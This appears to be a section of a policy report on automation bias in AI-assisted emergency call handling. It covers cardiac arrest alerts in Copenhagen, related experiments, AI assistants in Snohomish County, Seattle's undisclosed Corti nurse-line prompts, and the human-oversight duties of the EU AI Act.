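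The easier option depends on what the alert suggests. Accepting a Copenhagen alert meant sending an ambulance and a physician, while ignoring it required no action. A prompt to transfer the caller to a nurse line may offer a quick way to end a difficult call. Time pressure may therefore make call-takers more likely to dismiss alerts that call for a stronger response and to follow those that call for a weaker one. In both cases, this is the more dangerous error. No study of emergency calls appears to have tested whether time pressure has this effect.

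A brief by the AHRQ, an American government agency for health care research, links mental overload to errors, less flexible decisions and more reliance on default thinking. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift.

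People may also believe they have checked something when they have not. Chen and Ma describe a trainee in Nashville who complained that the training software had wrongly denied credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and heard "123 Main Street", but had not confirmed the spelling or the cross-streets. Under stress, the trainee had confused asking for the address with verifying it. A call-taker who hears "yes, he's breathing" after an alert could make the same mistake.

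The Copenhagen figures can be used to estimate whether checking an alert is worth the time. Of every 100 alerts, about 18 are correct and 82 are false. Acting on a correct alert immediately would lead to recognition about 20 seconds sooner, but checking it first would use up part of that time. The check times in the table are assumptions.

| Length of each check | Total time gained on the 18 arrests | Total time spent on the 82 other calls |
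|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 18 × 15 = 270 seconds | 82 × 5 = 410 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 18 × 10 = 180 seconds | 82 × 10 = 820 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 18 × 5 = 90 seconds | 82 × 15 = 1,230 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0 seconds | 82 × 20 = 1,640 seconds |

If each check takes 10 seconds, call-takers spend about 4.5 seconds on other calls for every second they gain on a cardiac arrest call. This may still be worthwhile, because 10 seconds usually matter much less to someone who has fainted than to someone whose heart has stopped.

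The table also leaves out the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise miss. Without alerts, Copenhagen dispatchers missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests, or about 1.7 of the 18. If a check reveals one of these, the patient could receive CPR for perhaps five minutes of the call instead of none. Across the 1.7 arrests, that would add about 510 seconds of CPR (1.7 × 300), far more than the gain from recognizing the other arrests sooner. The actual benefit would be smaller, since some callers cannot reach the patient and a check will not reveal every arrest.

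Checking cardiac arrest alerts would add little to a centre's total workload. The Copenhagen software flagged about 12 calls a day, so checking each one for 10 seconds would take two minutes a day across the whole service. Checking the stroke model tested in Bergen, which would produce about 30 false alerts a day, would take another five minutes. But each check falls in one of the busiest moments of a call. Some checks may add no time, because the call-taker was about to ask the same question anyway.

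### Experiments with time limits

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest medical experiment on time pressure. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

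The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the AI's prediction. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's prediction and F the final estimate, reliance is

|F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the participant disregarded the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

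| Result | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Participants relied significantly more on the AI when a countdown put them under time pressure, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement because of wrong advice. A judgement counted as correct if it placed the sample on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. When wrong advice did lead participants to abandon a correct judgement, their final estimates were further from the truth with the countdown than without it.

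The 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a meaningful change. If the estimates are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. Some judgements might also have changed without any advice, because tumour percentages are hard to estimate consistently. A group that assessed the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

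AI reduced the average error, but it helped less with the 25% decision. Participants switched from their own judgement to the AI's in 67 cases, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. These counts are more relevant to emergency calls than the average error, because a call-taker also has to choose between two responses.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) reanalysed the experiment and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. But those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted estimates tended to have relied on it more, so a call-taker's confidence after an alert may be a poor sign that the decision is sound.

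Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes used automation more often under time pressure, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly.

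Relying more on a machine can improve performance if the machine is better than the person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did at least as well as the aid. Cardiac arrest alerts are very different from this aid because they are usually false.

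### Experiments with harder tasks

Having more to check can also make a task more demanding. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. One drug in each case was dangerous for the patient. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, gave none in others, and in the rest warned about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. Students could check every drug in the system's built-in reference work.

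Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, while faulty ones increased it to 78%. When the software wrongly warned about the safe drug, students left it out in 64% of cases.

The easier cases had three drugs, while the harder ones had eight and more information about the patient. With faulty alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 79% of the easier cases and 75% of the harder ones. They followed the false alert in 69% of the easier cases and 64% of the harder ones. Neither difference was significant. Interrupting students with a dose calculation did not significantly change their errors either.

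These results may hide an effect of load, because error rates were already so high in the easier cases that they had little room to rise. The students also had no countdown and could take longer over harder cases, whereas a call-taker has to act quickly because the patient may be dying.

A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), examined how much students checked. They spent 34% of their time reading the drug reference when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were faulty and 18% when the alerts were correct. Students who made errors had read less. The share of time spent reading also fell from 34% in the easier cases to 20% in the harder ones.

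The harder cases took about twice as long, with a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds. But students spent roughly a minute reading the reference in either kind of case, which left about 8 seconds per drug in the harder cases, which had eight drugs, compared with 18 seconds in the others, which had three. These figures are approximate because the reading times exclude students who never opened the reference.

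Of the students who opened the reference entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% still followed the alert. They may have read the entry too quickly or failed to take it in.

An earlier analysis of the experiment complicates the idea that overload causes these errors. Students who missed the dangerous drug had experienced less mental load than those who caught it. Perhaps their load was lower because they had skipped the checking. If so, a drop in call-takers' NASA-TLX workload scores after a service introduces alerts could mean that they are checking less.

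Together, the experiments support the claim that people check less when there is more to check and rely more on a machine when time is short, but they do not consistently show that this leads to more errors. Differences in time limits, the aid's reliability and how hard its advice was to verify could all explain the conflicting results.

### Ava and Cora in Snohomish County

Vendors often promote AI as a way to reduce call-takers' workload. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, uses two assistants from the start-up Aurelian. Ava answers the non-emergency line, and Cora helps dispatchers during 911 calls. The county's centre serves about 900,000 people and receives up to 2,000 emergency calls a day, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*.

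Before Ava, 911 dispatchers also answered the non-emergency line, where callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes, KIRO 7 reports. The centre says non-emergency calls rose by 90% in five years. Ava has handled more than 200,000 of them since late 2024. KIRO 7 (2026) describes a demonstration in neighbouring Kitsap County in which Ava takes details of a theft from a car and texts the caller a link to an online report. When another caller says they may be following a drunk driver, Ava identifies a potential emergency and transfers the call to a dispatcher.

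Ava has probably taken over a lot of work. A reporter's test call lasted about three minutes, and 200,000 calls of that length would total 10,000 hours. Dispatchers will have saved less time than that, because they still review reports and take the calls Ava transfers. The saving would also be smaller if some callers gave up waiting before Ava was introduced.

During a severe storm on Ava's first two days, the non-emergency line received about 2,500 calls, three times the usual number. Ava flagged 149 of them (6%) as potential emergencies and transferred them to dispatchers. One caller's husband, who had a health condition, was trapped in a chair lift between floors. FOX 13 Seattle does not report how many of the flagged calls were real emergencies or how many emergencies Ava failed to flag.

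These figures come from the county and Aurelian, and they measure Ava's activity rather than its effect on dispatchers. The news reports include no workload ratings and don't compare 911 answering times before and after Ava was introduced. The county should be able to make that comparison from its call records, although changes in staffing or call volume could also affect the result.

Even less is known about Cora. Besides suggesting questions, it transcribes calls, helps locate callers and ticks off the information the dispatcher has collected. Aurelian's chief executive, Max Keenan, presents it as a way to get better outcomes on every call. It could save dispatchers from searching a binder and remind them of a question they have forgotten. But it also adds something to read while the caller is talking, and a hurried dispatcher could take a tick beside the address as proof that someone has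 verified it.

No one appears to have independently measured whether live transcription or translation lowers call-takers' workload. A transcript saves typing if it is accurate but adds work if the call-taker has to correct it. The evidence is better for software that reviews calls afterwards. Chen and Ma's system agreed with experts on 94% to 96% of its assessments in 1,244 real calls, although its developers ran the evaluation. Such a tool could relieve supervisors, who review fewer than 10% of calls by hand, without changing what a call-taker has to do during a call.

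### Fewer easy calls

If software answers routine calls, call-takers could have fewer easy calls between difficult ones. Hoang and colleagues cite an analysis of 911 calls in eight American cities, in which 18% to 34% concerned life-threatening emergencies and 23% to 38% were not urgent. Suppose a centre receives 25 life-threatening calls, 40 of medium priority and 35 that are not urgent. If software answers the non-urgent calls, life-threatening emergencies rise from 25% to 38% (25/65) of the calls that people answer.

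Each call-taker's load then depends on staffing. If the number of call-takers stays the same, each handles as many life-threatening calls as before and has more time between them. If the centre reduces its staff until each person answers as many calls as before, each handles about 54% more life-threatening calls. Snohomish County 911's director, Kurt Mills, told FOX 13 Seattle that AI would not lead to fewer jobs. But a centre could reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled.

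Over two weeks, Hoang and colleagues had 47 employees of an American emergency centre rate their irritation, stress, worry and fatigue from 0 to 100 before and after their shifts. When employees took one more emergency call an hour than usual, their irritation after the shift was about 2 points higher. Call volume had no significant effect on stress, worry or fatigue.

The study found no effect of especially difficult calls, such as childbirth, choking or a fatal injury. However, these averaged only one every 50 hours, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect. Employees who took more calls about matters such as loud parties or intoxicated people reported more worry after their shifts, which suggests that less urgent calls are not always restful. But the study did not count calls that needed no emergency response, the kind Ava mostly answers, so it cannot show whether those calls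 tire call-takers or give them a break.

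## Seattle: prompts to send callers to a nurse line instead of an ambulance

Since December 2023, the Seattle Fire Department has used software that listens to medical calls as dispatchers handle them and suggests which callers they could transfer to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance. AI in neighbouring Snohomish County, by contrast, keeps routine calls away from dispatchers. Seattle's prompts are the main public example of alerts that suggest a lower level of response. Most of the evidence about them comes from reporting by The Seattle Times rather than from research.

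### From finished calls to live prompts

The software comes from Corti, the Danish company behind the cardiac arrest model that researchers tested in Copenhagen. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Corti began listening to Seattle's calls before the pandemic to test whether its model could detect arrests there. In 2019, the Fire Department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement. The agreement described an application that would analyse voices, listen for intonation, filter out background noise and improve by training on real 911 calls.

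In the same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department about the risks. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), reprinted from The Seattle Times, she knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo also mentioned accents and disabilities. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently did very little about them.

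Chris Lombard, the department's assistant chief of resource management, said it first used Corti's AI only to review finished calls. Employees could listen to only a small percentage of calls, but the software could check many more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

Around that time, the department also rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software. A 2021 press release on Business Wire describes the software as a tool for managing the protocols that call-takers follow in real time, so it resembled a checklist more than an alert. This may explain why accounts of the early years conflict. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has provided real-time support in cities like Seattle since 2019, but Lombard says the department began using AI on live calls only later.

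The nurse line opened on 8 February 2022. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to nurses licensed in Washington State. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment with a physician, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

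AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late. But when the nurse line opened, the department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from these time standards and from tracking, as Beekman explains in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. A nurse who realizes that a caller is seriously ill can still order an ambulance, but the contract sets no limit on how long it may take.

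The department turned on the live prompts in December 2023. Corti's software now monitors every 911 medical call and sends the dispatcher a message when it rates a call as suitable for the nurse line. Lombard said the aim was to help dispatchers identify these calls more consistently.

### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

In 2022, a 71-year-old retiree named Pamela Hogan called 911, and the department transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, although she called 911 back several times. She later died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR. The wait was acceptable under AMR's contract. AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026.

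Hogan made her calls in 2022, before dispatchers received any live AI prompts. The dispatcher may have followed a protocol in Corti's software, but according to the department, no AI recommended the transfer. Some accounts wrongly connect the case with the prompts. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the software to "at least one wrongful death lawsuit", and Hogan's is the only such lawsuit in Beekman's reports.

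The case is still relevant to the prompts because it shows what can happen after a transfer, and the same exemption from time standards still applies to transferred callers, with or without a prompt. Under the cost rule for alerts, the longer a seriously ill caller has to wait after a wrong transfer, the more certain a dispatcher should be before following a prompt. But the city does not track these waits, so it cannot tell whether Hogan's wait was unusual or estimate how much harm a wrong prompt would probably do.

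### Disclosure in 2026

The department confirmed its use of live prompts in late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times started asking about them. The newspaper published its report on 14 June. The department had not told callers that AI was listening, and its website had no notice about it.

Corti had been mentioned publicly at least once before. During the previous mayor's term, The Urbanist listed it among the city's completed AI pilots, but described the test as audio analysis of "non-emergency calls". Residents were unlikely to learn from this description that software was analyzing every medical call to 911.

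The City Council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said that the department had limited units and a rapidly rising number of calls, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). He also acknowledged that the city stops tracking callers once they go to the nurse line, saying "they are now out of our system".

The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already do both. In Seattle, AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

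In May, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. At the September meeting, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details.

News of the 2019 warning followed in November, and experts called on the department to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* reports that the mayor's office has promised an update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI, and that the university's medical system has given neither results nor a timeline for its evaluation. These last details need confirmation, because NewsBreak used AI tools to summarize another outlet's story.

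### What the rise in transfers can show

In a 2024 Corti press release, the Fire Department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's "real-time prompting" with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. If dispatchers had been transferring 8,000 calls a year, the low end of the department's original forecast, the correction would mean 2,560 more transfers a year instead of 4,000.

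Even the corrected figure does not show whether the prompts gave good advice, because the department would report the same 32% increase whether or not the additional callers were suitable for the nurse line. Suppose dispatchers transferred 100 callers before the prompts, 5 of whom should have received an ambulance, and 32 more afterward. If all 32 were suitable for the nurse line, the number wrongly transferred would still be 5. If a quarter of them needed an ambulance, it would be 13.

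Nor does the figure show that the prompts caused the rise. Seattle has published no randomized comparison like the one in Copenhagen, and several other changes could have increased transfers:

- **More calls.** If the number of medical calls grew by 10% over the same period, the share that dispatchers transferred would have risen by only 20% (1.32/1.10).
- **Familiarity.** The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so dispatchers may still have been learning when to use it.
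- **Scarcity.** Dispatchers may have transferred more callers because fewer ambulances were free.
- **Attention from managers.** New training or instructions may have accompanied the software.

Seeing the prompts regularly may also have reminded dispatchers that the nurse line existed, leading them to transfer more callers even when no prompt appeared. The software would then have caused some of the increase without having assessed those callers as suitable.

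Sayre presented a later result at a Canadian symposium on cardiac arrest response, held by CanSAVE (2025) on 23 and 24 April. According to the symposium report, which Beekman cites, Sayre had hoped that the prompts would reduce the differences in how often dispatchers used the nurse line, but they did not.

This result is surprising if dispatchers generally followed the prompts. Over many shifts, each dispatcher should receive roughly the same mix of calls, and so a similar number of prompts. Those who rarely used the nurse line would have more suitable callers left to transfer, so following the prompts should have raised their transfer rates the most and narrowed the gap between dispatchers.

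If all dispatchers instead increased their transfers by the same proportion, the gap between them would widen. For example, if one dispatcher transfers 4% of medical calls and another 12%, a 32% increase for both would raise their rates to 5.3% and 15.8%, and the gap would grow from 8 percentage points to about 10.6. This could happen if dispatchers who already favoured the nurse line were also the most willing to accept prompts, or if something other than the prompts affected everyone.

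The lack of convergence therefore suggests that not all dispatchers simply obeyed the software. Some may still have followed nearly every prompt while others ignored them. Greater consistency would not have proved the prompts safe, because dispatchers who all accepted the same wrong prompts would also be consistent.

Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for calls about more serious conditions. The published results do not support so broad a claim. They suggest that the system can run on live calls and that transfers increased after its introduction, but not that the additional transfers were appropriate. In the quoted remarks, Sayre does not say whether the software would prompt dispatchers to send these patients more help or less.

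### The dispatcher's final say

The department's main defence is that its dispatchers remain in charge. Lombard said they have "the ultimate authority" over each call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti also says trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols. The department describes its approach as conservative because it limits live prompts to the nurse line. Corti says it does not own the Seattle data and may not use that data to train models for other customers.

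The absence of a penalty is important. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a nonprofit, told Beekman that incentives to agree with the AI could erode human control. But dispatchers who are free to ignore a prompt may still accept it without checking, as people have done in experiments on automation bias in other settings. Dispatchers may also feel pressure to transfer callers when ambulances are scarce, and the department's medical director has publicly presented a rise in transfers as a success.

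The department's defence is also in some tension with its original aim. Prompts can make dispatchers more consistent only if dispatchers sometimes give up their own first choice. The more often they do, the more callers' safety depends on the prompts being right, and the less reassuring it is that a person made the final decision.

Critics object mainly that outsiders cannot check how well the arrangement works. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that a caller whom the department wrongly diverts has a right to know how it happened. He also points out that people in an emergency cannot avoid the software, because they have no real alternative to 911. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the same university, says that it is not clear whether the system is good or bad, and that the public needs much more information.

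Another objection is that the city never reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Constantin (2026), in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, also reported that there had been no review. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not know how the department could have avoided one. There appears to be no official ruling on whether the ordinance covers the prompts.

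The city has reviewed other dispatch software. In *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, Garcia and Jones (2022) examined the department's computer-aided dispatch system, which recommends which units to send based on the caller's reported problem and location. The nurse-line prompts also recommend a response, but by analysing the caller's speech. They seem to need at least as much scrutiny.

The department has also been more open about a newer Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients and extracts information for the medical record. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a pilot in which crews tell patients about the transcription, patients can refuse it, and crew members check both the transcript and the extracted information before copying anything into the record. 911 callers currently get no such notice or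 choice, although a wrong nurse-line prompt could delay an ambulance.

Offering the same choice on an emergency call would be difficult because explaining it would take time and the caller may be frightened or confused. But the department could tell the public in advance how it uses the software, as the 2019 memo recommended, without delaying any calls.

### Callers whom the software may understand less well

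The 2019 memo addressed errors that affect some groups of callers more than others. In her newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender warns that speech technology does not work equally well for everyone and calls for evaluation across accents and other language varieties. Automatic transcription in emergency services had been her "nightmare example" for years before she learned of the Seattle system.

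Accents are only one possible source of error. Scoggins said Corti's software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. People express urgency differently, and a disability or the illness itself can change how someone speaks. If the software treats a slow, calm voice as a sign of a minor problem, it may wrongly suggest the nurse line for a seriously ill caller who speaks that way.

The software may also fail to detect that a caller has only a minor complaint, and therefore show no prompt. A missing prompt is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, so an evaluation should count the two errors separately for each group of callers.

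An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some callers. Suppose 1,000 callers need an ambulance, and the software handles the speech of 900 well but not that of the other 100. If it wrongly suggests the nurse line for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, it makes 28 errors (18 + 10), or 2.8% overall. This is close to the larger group's rate, but the error is five times as likely for callers in the smaller group.

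The dispatcher may not catch these errors, because calls that are difficult for the software can also be difficult for people. A dispatcher who cannot understand a caller well has less information for judging whether a prompt is wrong.

These are reasons to test whether the Seattle system treats groups unequally, but they do not show that it does. In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program*, the City of Seattle pledged to evaluate AI "through an equity lens", but it has published no such evaluation of the live prompts. The assessment of the transcription pilot covers the danger of inaccurate records, but its risk section does not cover differences by accent, language or race.

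### Records that would settle the dispute

Most of the disagreement about Seattle concerns facts that the department, Corti, AMR and local hospitals could establish together. The table below lists the most useful records.

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Each prompt, its time, and whether the dispatcher followed or refused it | How often do dispatchers follow prompts, and how many transfers happen without one? |
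| Each dispatcher's transfers as a share of medical calls, before and after December 2023 | Did transfers rise faster than calls, and which dispatchers changed? |
| Ambulances that nurses ordered, repeat calls to 911, and waiting times | How many transferred callers turned out to need more help, and how long did it take? |
| Emergency admissions and deaths after a transfer | How many serious illnesses did both the dispatcher and the nurse miss? |
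| Crews' findings after a dispatcher refused a prompt | Was the dispatcher right to send an ambulance? |
| All of the above by language, accent, disability, race, age and sex | Do some groups receive more wrong prompts or suffer more harm? |

Refused prompts would be especially informative because an ambulance crew may then examine the patient and find out whether the call was serious, which may not happen after an accepted prompt. However, dispatchers probably refuse the prompts that seem least plausible, so the error rate among refused prompts would overstate the rate among all prompts.

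Later upgrades also need careful interpretation, because a nurse may order an ambulance for a patient who was seriously ill from the start, whose condition has worsened, or who has no other way to reach a hospital. Reviewers would have to listen to the original calls to separate these cases, preferably without knowing whether a prompt had appeared. They would also need a sample of callers who never received an ambulance, since counting only upgrades would miss patients whose illness nobody recognized.

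## What the law requires of human oversight

In the European Union, an ambulance service that used prompts like Seattle's would eventually have to tell callers about the software, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties come from the EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The Act assigns duties to both the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of these duties apply only if the system is "high-risk". Under American federal law, by contrast, the software may not count as a medical device if a health professional can independently check the basis of its advice.

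### Which emergency-call tools are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide who gets help first. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), says emergency services will need to review some of their practices to comply.

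Judging by the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, cardiac arrest alerts are almost certainly high-risk. One example is a real-time assistant that transcribes a call, compares it with earlier calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. The Commission considers it high-risk because it helps the call-taker classify the call by severity. It reaches the same conclusion about software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue, even though a person decides which call to answer first. A system therefore remains high-risk even if a call-taker makes the final decision.

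Nurse-line prompts are probably high-risk too. They classify calls and influence whether an ambulance goes, and point 5(d) does not distinguish between raising and lowering the response.

The boundary is harder to draw for transcription. The Commission places a tool that transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords outside point 5(d), but it includes a police system that uses keywords to rank calls by urgency. A tool that shows "not breathing" in red may be outside the rules if the colour only makes the transcript easier to read, but it is probably high-risk if the colour is meant to signal an urgent call. Much depends on the purpose the provider states, so providers have a reason to understate what their products do.

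These examples show how the Commission interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts. In May 2026, the European Commission also sought comments on its more detailed *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### The exceptions in Article 6

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this in four situations:

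- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Estimating the probability of a cardiac arrest goes well beyond that.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. An arrest alert appears while the call-taker is still deciding.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This might cover software that reviews finished calls, but not a live alert.
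- It does preparatory work for an assessment. This is the provider's best argument, because a call-taker can treat the alert merely as a reason to ask another question.

The last argument probably fails as well. The European Commission applies this exception to a tool that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures, because the tool does not assess who needs help first. A cardiac arrest alert is an assessment of the patient. A provider could argue that the alerts have no material influence, since visible alerts barely changed recognition in the Copenhagen trial. But the provider sells them for the sole purpose of influencing call-takers.

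Systems that profile people also cannot use the exceptions. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes automated predictions about a person's health, and a cardiac arrest alert seems to be such a prediction.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, and no authority has to check that decision before the product goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a serious gap, because a tool that only "supports" a decision can still lead people to rely on it too much. If the provider claims an exception, the Act's clause on automation bias does not apply. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

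### Article 14 and the cardiac arrest alert

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to the Copenhagen alert.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the alert |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Know that about 18 in 100 alerts are correct and that the software misses about 15% of arrests. See immediately when it is down |
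| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias) | Keep asking about breathing, whether or not an alert appears |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read "Suspect cardiac arrest" as a warning that is usually false, preferably with the words that triggered it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Ignore an alert, or scale back the response after accepting a false one |
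| Intervene or stop the system safely | Turn the alerts off and continue with the ordinary protocol |

Dispatchers in the trial could ignore any alert, which is the power that public discussion of human oversight usually emphasizes. They had much less help understanding the system, because the screen did not explain alerts or report outages. The trial took place before the Act, but a provider that sold the same design under the new rules would probably have to improve it.

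Under Article 14, the provider can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. An outage warning belongs in the product, but practice with false alerts is easier for the deployer, here the ambulance service, to organize.

Someone other than the call-taker can do part of the oversight. A supervisor is better placed than the call-taker to notice that alerts have become less accurate over several months, or to switch them off. But only the call-taker, or someone else listening to the same call, can disregard an alert in time to affect what happens to the patient.

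### What Article 26 requires of the ambulance service

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For a cardiac arrest alert, competence includes recognizing that a caller who reports "snoring" may be describing gasping. Training should cover the software's typical mistakes as well as how to operate it.

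A call-taker has real authority only if managers accept reasonable overrides, including some that turn out to be wrong. Support must also include time, because a call-taker with several callers waiting may have the authority to question a prompt but no opportunity to do so.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to create a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs would supply some of the records missing in Seattle, such as when a prompt appeared, but might not show what happened to the patient.

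A deployer of an Annex III system that helps make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. Seattle did not do this. Article 26 does not specify how to inform someone in the middle of an emergency, and a public notice might not reach them. A public ambulance service must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but can draw on its data protection assessment.

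A weaker training duty already applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An ambulance service could satisfy this duty without meeting the requirements of Article 26.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made this change but did not amend Article 14 or Article 26.

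| Situation | Date |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system that is not a regulated product | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is high-risk only because of product law | 2 August 2028 |
| New system that is high-risk for both reasons | No explicit rule, but probably 2 December 2027 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other older systems | Only if the design changes significantly |

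A cardiac arrest alert could easily be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Article 6(2). Article 6(1) would apply because EU law generally treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, and an outside body must assess such software if its errors could cause death. Article 6(2) would apply because of point 5(d).

Under the Omnibus, the provider in such cases follows the medical device assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements for the system. But the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, has no rule for systems that belong to both groups.

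The wording favours the earlier date, because the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and Article 113 makes no exception for those that are also medical devices. A provider could reply that the EU gave product manufacturers more time for good reason, and that splitting one medical device assessment between two deadlines makes little sense. That argument is reasonable, but a service that relied on it would risk breaking the law for eight months.

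Classification as a medical device could also change the provider's duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit overlapping requirements. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26, so an ambulance service would keep its duty to assign competent overseers even if the provider's duties became lighter.

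Systems already on the market get more time. The extension depends on when the first unit of the same type and model went on sale or into use, so a service could buy an older design after December 2027 and still get the extra time. The Copenhagen service already uses its model every day, and as a public body it may have until August 2030 to comply. Retraining the model might count as a significant design change and bring that date forward.

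### The automation-bias clause

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and doubt that anyone will be able to enforce it well. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and many may conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. Judging by Skitka's experiment, such a warning would probably do little to protect a caller whose cardiac arrest the software missed.

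The clause binds the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the ambulance service determines staffing, workload and most of the training. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should require deployers to address it too, as far as they control its causes.

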